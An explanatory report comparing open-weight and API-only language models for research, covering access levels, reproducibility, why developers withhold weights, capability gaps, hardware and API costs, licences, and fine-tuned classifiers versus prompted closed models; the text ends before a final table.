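# Downloadable and API-only language models as research tools: access, reproducibility and evaluation

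## What is the difference between a model you can download and one you can only query?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Researchers study these models and also use them as tools, for instance to label newspaper articles or grade essays. Some developers publish a model as files that anyone can copy and run. Others, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with their strongest models, keep the files and let outsiders send text to the model and get text back. Researchers who have the files can look inside the model, alter it, and run it again in ten years, while those who can only query it depend on the company for all of that.

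Closed models are more capable than downloadable ones, though their lead is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the two groups on an index that estimates general capability from many tests. On 3 December 2026, the top closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The top downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier.

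### Next-token prediction, weights and prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test sentence that is roughly this: Marissa went camping without her pillow, so she stuffed an old sweater with... Suppose a model gives "clothes" a probability of 0.30, "leaves" 0.02 and "water" 0.0001 (these figures are invented). This makes "leaves" 200 times as likely as "water". A researcher needs that ratio to test whether the model's predictions fit the physical world, since a sweater stuffed with leaves could serve as a pillow and one filled with water could not. A researcher who can see only the model's most likely answer, "clothes",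 can't calculate the ratio.

Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these numbers, the log-probabilities: here about −1.2, −3.9 and −9.2. The reason is practical. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For a long text this product is tiny. Logarithms turn it into a sum that a computer can handle.

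To write text, the program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the input, computes a new distribution and repeats. Most systems pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, rather than always taking the most probable one. The user can sharpen or flatten these probabilities with a setting called temperature. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that a model's behaviour therefore depends on such settings as well as on the model itself.

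A model calculates the probabilities using fixed numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer sets these by pretraining, which starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step over a very large body of text, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that really came next. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading a model means copying its weights, along with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the code that runs the calculation. Michaelov and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose release contains enough for a user to compute the full probability distribution for any input.

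A pretrained model continues text, which is rarely the exact task a researcher has in mind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compares two common ways to adapt a model to a task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of a single task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. To sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, for example, the researcher trains the model on correctly labelled reviews. This changes the weights and produces a new model that specialises in film reviews. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher writes perhaps twenty labelled reviews into the input, adds one without a label, and has the model continue the text; the most likely continuation is a label. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, because that was how many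 fitted into GPT-3's 2,048-token input. They call the method one-shot prompting when it uses one example, and zero-shot when it uses only an instruction.

Fine-tuning needs a new dataset for every task, and the model may learn accidental features of that dataset that don't hold elsewhere. Few-shot prompting needs hardly any data, but before GPT-3 its results were far worse than those of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also requires some way to change the model's weights, whereas prompting can be done through a text box.

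### From BERT to GPT-3

In the years just before GPT-3, most research groups downloaded a pretrained model and fine-tuned it. The standard models were Google's BERT (2018), whose larger version has roughly 300 million weights, and T5 (2019), whose largest version has 11 billion. BERT differs a little from the description above because Google trained it to fill in blanked-out words in the middle of a text, but groups used it in much the same way. Previously, they had designed a separate program for each task and fed it pretrained representations of words. Now, as Brown and colleagues recount, they could fine-tune the whole pretrained model instead. Google released BERT under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Each group therefore had its own model on its own disk and could give it to anyone who doubted the result.

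GPT-3 departed from earlier practice in how it was tested and how it was released. It was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type, and Brown and colleagues tested it by prompting alone, leaving fine-tuning to future work. On some tasks, it matched fine-tuned models when given a few examples in the input. OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to a model on the company's servers and receive the output. The company gave commercial and safety reasons for this choice.

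A company that sells only text input and output can still serve researchers if they can set the model a new task using text alone. La Malfa and colleagues accordingly regard learning from examples in the prompt as the best-suited method for models offered as a service. But researchers who use these services gave up having their own copy of the model. Michaelov and colleagues consider BERT and T5 primarily scientific artifacts, while the systems that followed became parts of commercial products such as ChatGPT, with hundreds of millions of users and developers who disclose less and less as they compete. Surveys that Michaelov and colleagues cite nevertheless find that studies with closed models are common and, in many cases, growing in number.

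People can prompt open models and fine-tune some closed ones, although the history of these models makes it easy to associate fine-tuning with open models and prompting with closed ones. Large downloadable models that people prompt just as they prompt GPT-3 have been available for years. Lambert's (2026) Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, starts a timeline of the important ones with LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Some companies also fine-tune closed models for customers.

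### Degrees of access

There are several levels of access between a chat window and a complete release. Lambert, following a 2023 scheme by Irene Solaiman, treats openness as a spectrum. Five steps are enough for research purposes, and each adds to what the researcher has.

| Access | What the researcher holds | Example, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | A conversation window and the text that appears in it | ChatGPT in a browser |
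| API | A model name to call from a program; control of the input and some settings; text output, sometimes with log-probabilities | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning API | The same, plus the use of a version tuned on the researcher's own examples, which stays on the provider's servers | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Open weights | A copy of the weights, tokenizer and running code, to inspect, alter and keep | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
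| Fully open model | The same, plus training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints | K2-Horizon |

A finding from a chat product is about the whole product, not just a language model. The company may add hidden instructions before the user's question, filter the answer, search the web or draw on the user's past conversations. Michaelov and colleagues point out that there may even be several language models behind one chat window.

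An API removes some of this. The researcher writes the instructions, can send ten thousand inputs overnight, and can fix certain settings, but the provider decides which settings exist. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* state that Gemini 4 Neon, generally available since 18 November 2026, has four levels of "thinking", the intermediate reasoning a model produces before it answers. A caller can choose among these levels, but a request that tries to set a thinking budget directly returns an error.

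Fine-tuning APIs also let customers change a model's weights indirectly. The customer supplies labelled examples. As Google Cloud describes its own service, it adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to the labels and stores the tuned model in one of its cloud regions. The customer can then use the tuned model but never receives a file. Google made this service generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and says the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

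The next step, to open weights, is a large one. Once a group has its own copy, the developer can no longer change it or switch it off. The group can read out every probability, record the model's internal activity as it runs, and fine-tune it by any method. However, the copy may be too large for the group to run itself. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion weights, which even at half a byte each come to 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer. Many groups therefore pay a hosting company to run open-weight models and use them through an API. Google Cloud, for example, rents out DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such a model is still open, because anyone who distrusts the host can obtain the weights and run them elsewhere. Users can't do this with Claude Fable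 5.2, which other cloud companies may serve only by arrangement with Anthropic.

A model that is "open" in this sense may still have licence conditions, and its training data usually stay private. La Malfa and colleagues note that LLaMA's licence forbade users to train other models on its output. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires for AI. Some releases fall in between, such as Lambert's example of Nemotron, for which the chip company Nvidia publishes much but not all of the training data.

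Fully open models are no longer all small. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) presents six, ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, along with their pretraining data, training logs, code, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from every stage of training. Four of the six were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text with the same recipe, so researchers can compare them to study the effect of size without the data also changing. *Olmo 3*, released in November 2025 by Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, also lets users trace the models back to their training data. With only the weights, a researcher can see how a model responds to a test question but can't check whether the question was in its training text.

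### Reproducibility and replication

The degree of access to a model affects both reproduction and replication, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a team gives GPT-3 a hundred sentences like the one about the sweater, and in 80 of them the model gives the physically possible word a higher probability than the impossible one. The team concludes that language models tend to favour what is physically possible. The result is reproducible if others also get 80 using GPT-3, the same sentences and the same procedure. The conclusion is replicated if a new study, with new sentences or a different model, also supports it.

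A result can pass one check and fail the other. A second team might get exactly 80 on the original sentences but only 52 on a new set, barely better than a coin toss, because the possible words in the original set happened to be the more common ones. The score of 80 would be reproducible, but the conclusion drawn from it would be wrong. A result can also hold up on a new test when the original experiment can't be rerun, and with closed models this happens for reasons unrelated to the quality of the study. OpenAI has retired the original GPT-3, so no outsider can rerun the hundred sentences on it, though anyone can try the idea on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Papers don't all use the terms in the same way. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on retired models "can no longer be replicated", meaning that nobody can repeat the same experiment.

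Open weights help most directly with reproducibility, since they let the second team start from the identical model. Results may still differ, because Michaelov and colleagues warn that differences in hardware, software versions and numerical precision can alter a model's output. They advise researchers to record their hardware, software versions and code. Replication doesn't require the original model, but it does require a second one that allows the same measurement. For the sweater sentences, that means a model that lets users look up the probability of a word it would never have written.

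## Why are the strongest models withheld, and what does it cost to work without them?

In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version, because it worried that people would use the model to write things like phishing emails. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full weights. A year later, it sold access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, instead of publishing the weights.

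OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for withholding its models' weights when it launched the API. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights. Finally, a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but it can't take back files that people have downloaded. OpenAI (2024) defended the decision in a March comment to the NTIA, a US government agency collecting views on open weights. It quoted its earlier points about revenue and misuse but left out the one about size.

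### How the reasons have held up

Size has always been the weakest of these reasons for withholding weights. Large models are expensive to run, which is a good reason to offer an API, but a company can publish the weights as well. Moonshot AI does both with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and so does Amazon with Ergo, a model for programming tasks that it released on 1 December 2026.

Other groups also trained large models of their own to get the weights. In February 2022, EleutherAI, a mostly volunteer collective, released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights, along with its training data. EleutherAI took many of the training settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. In May, Meta released OPT-175B, which has as many weights as GPT-3. Meta's team argued that restricted access was holding back research on robustness, bias and toxicity. In July, BigScience, an international collaboration of about a thousand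 researchers, released the slightly larger BLOOM. OPT-175B and BLOOM gave researchers models of GPT-3's size to examine, about two years after GPT-3 itself. However, their weights were different from GPT-3's, so nobody could use them to rerun a GPT-3 experiment.

The revenue argument has held up much better. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion and attribute its rise to coding and agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks). They consider two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, capable of many of the same tasks. If the licence allows, a hosting company can sell access to a downloadable model without having paid to train it. A developer that keeps its model closed avoids this competition.

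Companies can also have commercial reasons to publish weights. OpenAI's 2024 comment mentions brand, recruiting, and outside developers who build on a company's technology. A company can get some of these benefits and still protect sales by publishing a weaker model and keeping its best one closed. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before the closed GPT-5. The research organisation Epoch AI scores them at 141 and 150 respectively on its capabilities index. That gap is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months later.

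By 2024, OpenAI could point to a real case of misuse. Together with Microsoft, it had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and shut them out. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI knowing. But users who lose access to one model can turn to another, and the alternatives are now good. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test in which GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

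Withholding a model therefore delays misuse by some months, if other developers keep publishing. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the most advanced capabilities would eventually spread and that an API-only period could give defenders time to prepare. Half a year can make a big difference to someone who has to secure a hospital's computers. But this delay is no reason to withhold an old model. Downloadable models overtook the original GPT-3 years ago, so publishing its weights now would give criminals nothing new and would let researchers rerun the many studies that used it.

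### Irreversible release and outside scrutiny

The best argument for withholding weights is that a company can publish them later but can't take them back once it has. Its tests may miss a dangerous ability that users discover a month after release. With an API, the company can then add a filter, restrict the model to certain customers or switch it off. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter and can often train away its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

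A developer that publishes weights has to take its precautions before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. In 2024, OpenAI advised testing what a malicious user could turn a model into by fine-tuning it. The company did this with gpt-oss-120b before release, training it on biology and hacking tasks, and concluded that even the altered model fell short of the level it classes as high risk.

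The objection to withholding models is that outsiders can't properly check a model they can't open. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research on a model's internal mechanisms is impossible with a closed model, and that sometimes even open weights aren't enough without the training data. OpenAI itself counts academic research on model internals among the benefits of open weights. In 2020, however, it offered an academic access programme for its API. Tens of thousands of people applied. The company started with a very limited number and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so it was choosing both who examined its models and what they studied.

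A company could allow scrutiny without publishing the weights by letting selected researchers study them on its own machines. Some safety evaluators do get more access than the public, but few researchers will ever be selected. The irreversibility of publication is a strong reason to withhold a model that can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can do. If downloadable models have already matched it, the case for scrutiny is stronger, because publication adds little risk.

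### The capability gap

How much a researcher gives up by working with open weights depends on how one measures the gap. Raschka takes each open-weight model's score and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model. The lag at launch did not narrow steadily across earlier releases. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026. Groups that may use only American models face a longer wait, since the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

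Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. This test is generous to open models, because Epoch AI treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of repeated resamples of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag was six months. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may still be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

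Four months is a reasonable working figure for the end of 2026, but the gap varies greatly between tasks. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo alongside its open and closed competitors, and these are the best results from each side on five of the tests:

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 89.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 90.8 |
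| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (science) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Claude Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal test) | Ergo, 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself and has a model to sell, but the pattern is clear. Open models match closed ones on ordinary professional work and some programming, but score about half as high on scientific tasks and less than a third as high on very long ones. A political scientist sorting speeches by topic probably loses nothing by choosing an open model, but someone using one to study what AI agents can achieve over days of work would get a badly outdated answer.

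### Memory

To look inside an open-weight model, a group first has to load it. The weights must fit into the memory of the accelerators, which are the processors, usually graphics chips, that do the calculation:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model of GPT-3's size, such as OPT-175B, needs 175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 GB of memory for its weights. Many universities own accelerators with 80 GB each, so a research group would need at least five (350 / 80 ≈ 4.4). Five would leave only 50 GB for everything else, chiefly the intermediate results stored for each token the model has processed. The group would probably use a standard server with eight.

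Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running the model. Alongside each weight, the usual method stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 175 billion weights therefore needs 2.8 terabytes, or thirty-five accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones.

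Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which is the same size. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes (AMD, 2026). They would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, but Moonshot stores most of the weights at about half a byte each. The files would still fill twenty 80 GB accelerators. AMD ran the model on eight of its newer MI355X accelerators, which have 288 GB each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. This leaves roughly 740 GB free.

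The model's design reduces the computation needed but not the memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a "mixture of experts", in which much of the network is divided into 896 parts, called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Each token uses only 104 billion weights, but all 2.8 trillion must be loaded because the next token may need different experts.

Smaller models are easier to run. TrustList's *Ergo* lists three versions of Amazon's 1.1-trillion-weight model, at 626 GB, 1.17 terabytes and 2.22 terabytes. They differ in how precisely they store each weight, so a study should state which one it used. The smallest fits on eight 80 GB accelerators with 14 GB to spare, which is too little for serious work. By contrast, OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80 GB accelerator. A department that already owns one can therefore study a model from August 2025 while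 paying only for electricity and someone's time.

### Renting, hosted models and API prices

A group without the hardware can rent it or pay a hosting company for each token. Suppose it wants to label 100,000 newspaper articles of 1,000 tokens each. TrustList lists Ergo on Amazon's cloud at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so the 100 million input tokens would cost $100. If the model writes 500 tokens for each article, including its reasoning and the label, the 50 million output tokens would cost another $150, for a total of $250.

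Suppose the group rents eight accelerators at an assumed price of $4 an hour each. The server costs $32 an hour, so it's cheaper than the hosted model only if the job takes less than eight hours, including the time to copy the weights onto the machine and get the software working. If the group keeps the server for a 30-day month, it pays about $23,000, whether or not the machine is busy. Renting saves money when use is heavy and continuous. It can also be the only option for a group that isn't allowed to send confidential interviews to a hosted service, or one that needs access to the model's internal activity.

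Closed models usually cost more per token. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed one on a general index, at 60% of the price. It also found an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. At those ratios, a job that costs $250 on an open model would cost about $420 or $830 on a closed one, and few research projects would fail because of that difference.

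Costs rise quickly when tasks are long. Amazon reports an average cost of $1.41 per software task for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Running 500 such tasks five times each, to see how much the results vary, would cost about $3,500 with Ergo. The price per token predicts these costs poorly, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same task.

A hosted open-weight model is the cheapest choice for most research that needs only text input and output, though some hosts serve altered versions of the models they advertise. Commercial hosts also normally return only text and perhaps some log-probabilities, so researchers who use them can't examine the model's internals, even though its weights are openly available.

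### Shared facilities for looking inside models

Publicly funded facilities fill part of this gap. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own accelerators and lets researchers inspect them remotely. A researcher uses a free software library called NNsight to write a short program on a laptop, specifying what to record or change while the model runs. The library sends the program to NDIF, which runs it and returns the results. Many people can use the same loaded copy because each person's changes apply only to their own run.

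With the sentence about the sweater, a researcher could first run the model on a version in which Marissa has brought her pillow, and save the numbers that one layer of the network produces. The researcher would then run the original sentence, replace that layer's numbers with the saved ones and let the calculation continue. If the probability of "clothes" falls, the layer probably carries information about the missing pillow. No commercial API for text allows this experiment. In its pilot phase, NDIF offered it on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up 810 GB at two bytes each, enough to require eleven 80 GB accelerators.

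The European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF) uses the same software on a cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers from across Europe tried it in a 2025 pilot study, with models that included GPT-2 and a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. The platform was mostly stable, but downloading recorded activity was slow and some runs broke off. The pilot was small, and its models were well below today's best. Users of both facilities also depend on somebody else's choice of models, though they can repeat an experiment elsewhere if they find enough accelerators.

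### Licences

Licence conditions can also limit a study. Epoch AI classes the use of open-weight models as unrestricted, restricted or non-commercial only, and the class can change between versions. It lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as restricted, and Kimi K2.5, from two months later, as unrestricted. Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo each have their own licence. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) calls Ergo's terms more generous than the name suggests, but not open source.

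A non-commercial clause can exclude an industry partner. A ban on training other models with the output, like the one in Meta's Llama 2 licence, rules out the common method of having a large model write training examples for a small one. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, including giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. A hospital could probably test BLOOM on old exam questions under those terms, but it couldn't run a trial in which patients receive the model's advice.

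Limits on redistribution affect reproducibility most directly. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record when and where they downloaded a model and to keep a copy to share if the original disappears, but researchers can share it only if the licence allows it. Meta gave the full OPT-175B only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence, so anyone who wanted to check a result obtained with it first had to ask Meta for access.

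## Does a fine-tuned small model do as well as a prompted closed one?

A small fine-tuned model usually classifies texts better than a prompted closed one if the researcher has a few hundred labelled examples. The closed model is the better choice when there are no labels, and it can do as well as the fine-tuned one when the categories mean exactly what their names suggest. Some small models run on a laptop, so groups that can't run the largest open-weight models still have a good option.

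### Labels, loss and gradient steps

Fine-tuning starts from texts that people have labelled. Meher's guide for political scientists, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), gives a typical example. Meher trained ModernBERT, a free model with 149 million weights, to sort reports of terrorist attacks into nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping and hijacking. The labels came from 170,623 pre-2017 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database.

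The training program adds a small layer that turns the model's internal numbers into one score per category. It then repeats four steps:

1. It runs a small batch of examples (16 in Meher's case) through the model and gets a probability for each category.
2. It computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The usual loss for one example is −log(p), where p is the probability of the correct category. If p is 0.30, the loss is 1.20, and if p is 0.90, it is 0.11.
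3. It computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew.
4. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Meher's learning rate was 0.00003, so by this formula a weight with a gradient of 2 would fall by 0.00006. Meher's program, like most, also adjusted the size of each step using running averages of earlier gradients. Five passes through the training set took about 53,000 steps and four hours on one accelerator.

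Rare categories are hard to learn this way. The training set had 83,710 bombings and only 613 hijackings, so Meher made each hijacking count 136 times as much in the loss. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was still only 0.37 for hijackings, compared with 0.95 for bombings.

Researchers also need labelled texts that they don't train on. They use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and a test set to measure the final result. The number of training labels a paper reports therefore understates how many texts somebody had to label.

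### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, which are tables of numbers. If one of these matrices, W, has d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns.

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

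The researcher chooses the rank r, which is small, and α, which sets the strength of the correction. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, used r = 16 and α = 32 to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the numbers of weights to train are:

full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

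LoRA with r = 16: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072

LoRA trains 1/128 as many weights as full fine-tuning. This reduces the memory for this matrix from about 268 MB, at 16 bytes per weight, to about 36 MB. Nearly all of that 36 MB holds the frozen W, at two bytes per weight. BA can represent only a limited range of changes to W, but these are often enough to teach a model a set of categories. A group can publish A and B as a small file for anyone with the same base model to add to their copy.

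### PET against GPT-3

*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) made the first direct comparison of the two approaches, soon after GPT-3 came out. It compared ALBERT, a downloadable model with 223 million weights, with GPT-3, which is 785 times as large. The models were tested on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, such as answering a yes-or-no question about a passage. Each model had 32 labelled examples per task. GPT-3 received them in its prompt, while Schick and Schütze used theirs to fine-tune ALBERT.

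Ordinary fine-tuning does poorly with so few examples because the new layer starts with random weights and must learn what each label means. Schick and Schütze's method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), avoids this by turning the task into a fill-in-the-blank question. To classify a restaurant review, a researcher could add "It was ___" to the end and let "great" stand for a favourable review and "bad" for an unfavourable one. ALBERT, like BERT, learned to fill in blanks in pretraining, so its probabilities for these words are already useful. If it gives "bad" a probability of 0.06 and "great" 0.02, PET ignores all other words and gives the review a 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75 probability of being unfavourable. Fine-tuning on the 32 examples then raises the probability of the right word. On three of the tasks, PET averaged 66.6 and ordinary fine-tuning 43.0.

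Schick and Schütze also used up to 20,000 unlabelled texts per task, which GPT-3 did not have. They wrote several patterns for most tasks, fine-tuned three copies of ALBERT on each pattern, and used all the copies together to label the extra texts. They then trained a final classifier on those labels. This method, PET, averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test sets, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3. A version that repeated the labelling in several rounds reached 75.4. All three scores were well below the 89.3 that T5, a much larger model than ALBERT, reached after fine-tuning on the full training sets.

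The unlabelled texts don't explain PET's lead. On the same three tasks, the copies of ALBERT did slightly better when Schick and Schütze used them without the final classifier trained on those texts. The choice of patterns mattered more. With the wording from the GPT-3 paper, PET averaged 63.1 on those tasks, below GPT-3's 65.4. A different random sample of 32 examples also lowered PET's average to about 63. It is fairer to call the result a tie, which was still remarkable for a model of ALBERT's size. Schick and Schütze couldn't get access to GPT-3's API, so they compared PET with GPT-3's published scores and couldn't try their own patterns on GPT-3.

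### Research tasks before and after 2024

Researchers who label texts for a study can usually collect more than 32 examples, which favours fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with five fine-tuned models, each with fewer than 500 million weights. The best fine-tuned model outperformed all three on each of the four tasks. In judging whether a news article about the US economy was positive or negative, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4. In judging whether a tweet supported Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, the best fine-tuned model scored 94%, compared with 61% for Claude 3 Opus.

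One of the other results looks wrong. When asked whether German political texts expressed anger, Claude 3 Opus was right only 15% of the time. Because this was a yes-or-no question, reversing every answer would have raised its accuracy to 85%. A fault in the prompt or the scoring is a more likely explanation than an inability to recognise anger. Bucher and Martini's finding about how many labelled examples are needed is more useful. They retrained one model with between 50 and 1,000 examples and found that most of the improvement came by 200 to 500.

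In early 2026, Meher tested newer models on a harder task. Nine models classified the same 2,000 attacks into nine categories. The prompted models received a list of the categories but no examples.

| Model | How Meher used it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT (pretrained on texts about conflict) | Fine-tuned | 79.70% |
| ModernBERT | Fine-tuned | 75.80% |
| ConflLlama (8 billion weights) | Fine-tuned | 72.85% |
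| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted, closed | 65.85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompted, closed | 60.95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompted through an API, open weights | 56.45% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | Prompted, open weights | 51.90% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Prompted, open weights | 31.25% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Prompted, open weights | 31.10% |

Training on the task made a bigger difference than size. ConflLlama, a fine-tuned Llama model the same size as the Llama 3.1 in the table, was right more than twice as often. However, the fine-tuned models were trained on up to 170,623 labelled attacks, which few research projects could match, and Meher compared them with cheap closed models rather than the strongest ones.

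The scores by category help explain the gap. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.95, as good as fine-tuned ModernBERT. On the category "Unknown", all three models that Meher prompted through APIs scored below 0.10, while ConfliBERT scored 0.65. A model can easily classify a report that mentions an explosion without fine-tuning, but it can't tell from the word "Unknown" when the database's coders gave up on assigning a type.

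Meher argues that fine-tuning is also cheaper, but the costs are close. Training ModernBERT cost $5 to $15 in rented computing. One pass through the 37,709 incidents in the full test set would cost between $4 and $19, depending on the API, and testing several prompts would multiply that. The fine-tuned model was much faster. It classified all 37,709 incidents on a MacBook in five and a half minutes, while the APIs took 77 minutes for the sample of 2,000. The comparison leaves out labeling, the largest cost, because the database's labels already existed. If a coder needs a minute per incident, labeling 170,623 incidents takes more than 2,800 hours and labeling 500 takes about eight.

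### Closed models of late 2026

Typed decision models, a new kind of closed model, have made prompting cheaper and easier to compare with a trained classifier. They take a text and a question with fixed options, and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the classifiers in 24 published papers with Jev, keeping each paper's test data and scoring. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, including five of the six with two categories but none of the five with more than 300 categories. Where the original method had been trained on the paper's labels, Jev matched it on only 4 of 38 test sets. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave nearly the same overall results. Šuppa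 and Kopčan chose many hard cases on purpose, so Jev could probably replace a larger share of classifiers in a random sample of papers.

They then picked 13 cases where Jev had fallen short and gave each approach the same 500 training labels. Fine-tuning RoBERTa or DeBERTa, which are small BERT-type models, closed a median of 59% of the gap between Jev's prompt-only score and the score of the paper's method. Using the labels to improve the questions put to Jev closed 72%, at a typical cost of $1.66. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, with LoRA closed 97% after about an hour of training on one accelerator. Pooled over nearly all the cases, the small models and the improved questions were about equally accurate. All three approaches also used several hundred validation labels, so each needed about 900 to 1,500 labels in total.

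Iqbal and colleagues found that the number of labels needed to beat Jev varies greatly with the task. Their scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, average F1 over the categories:

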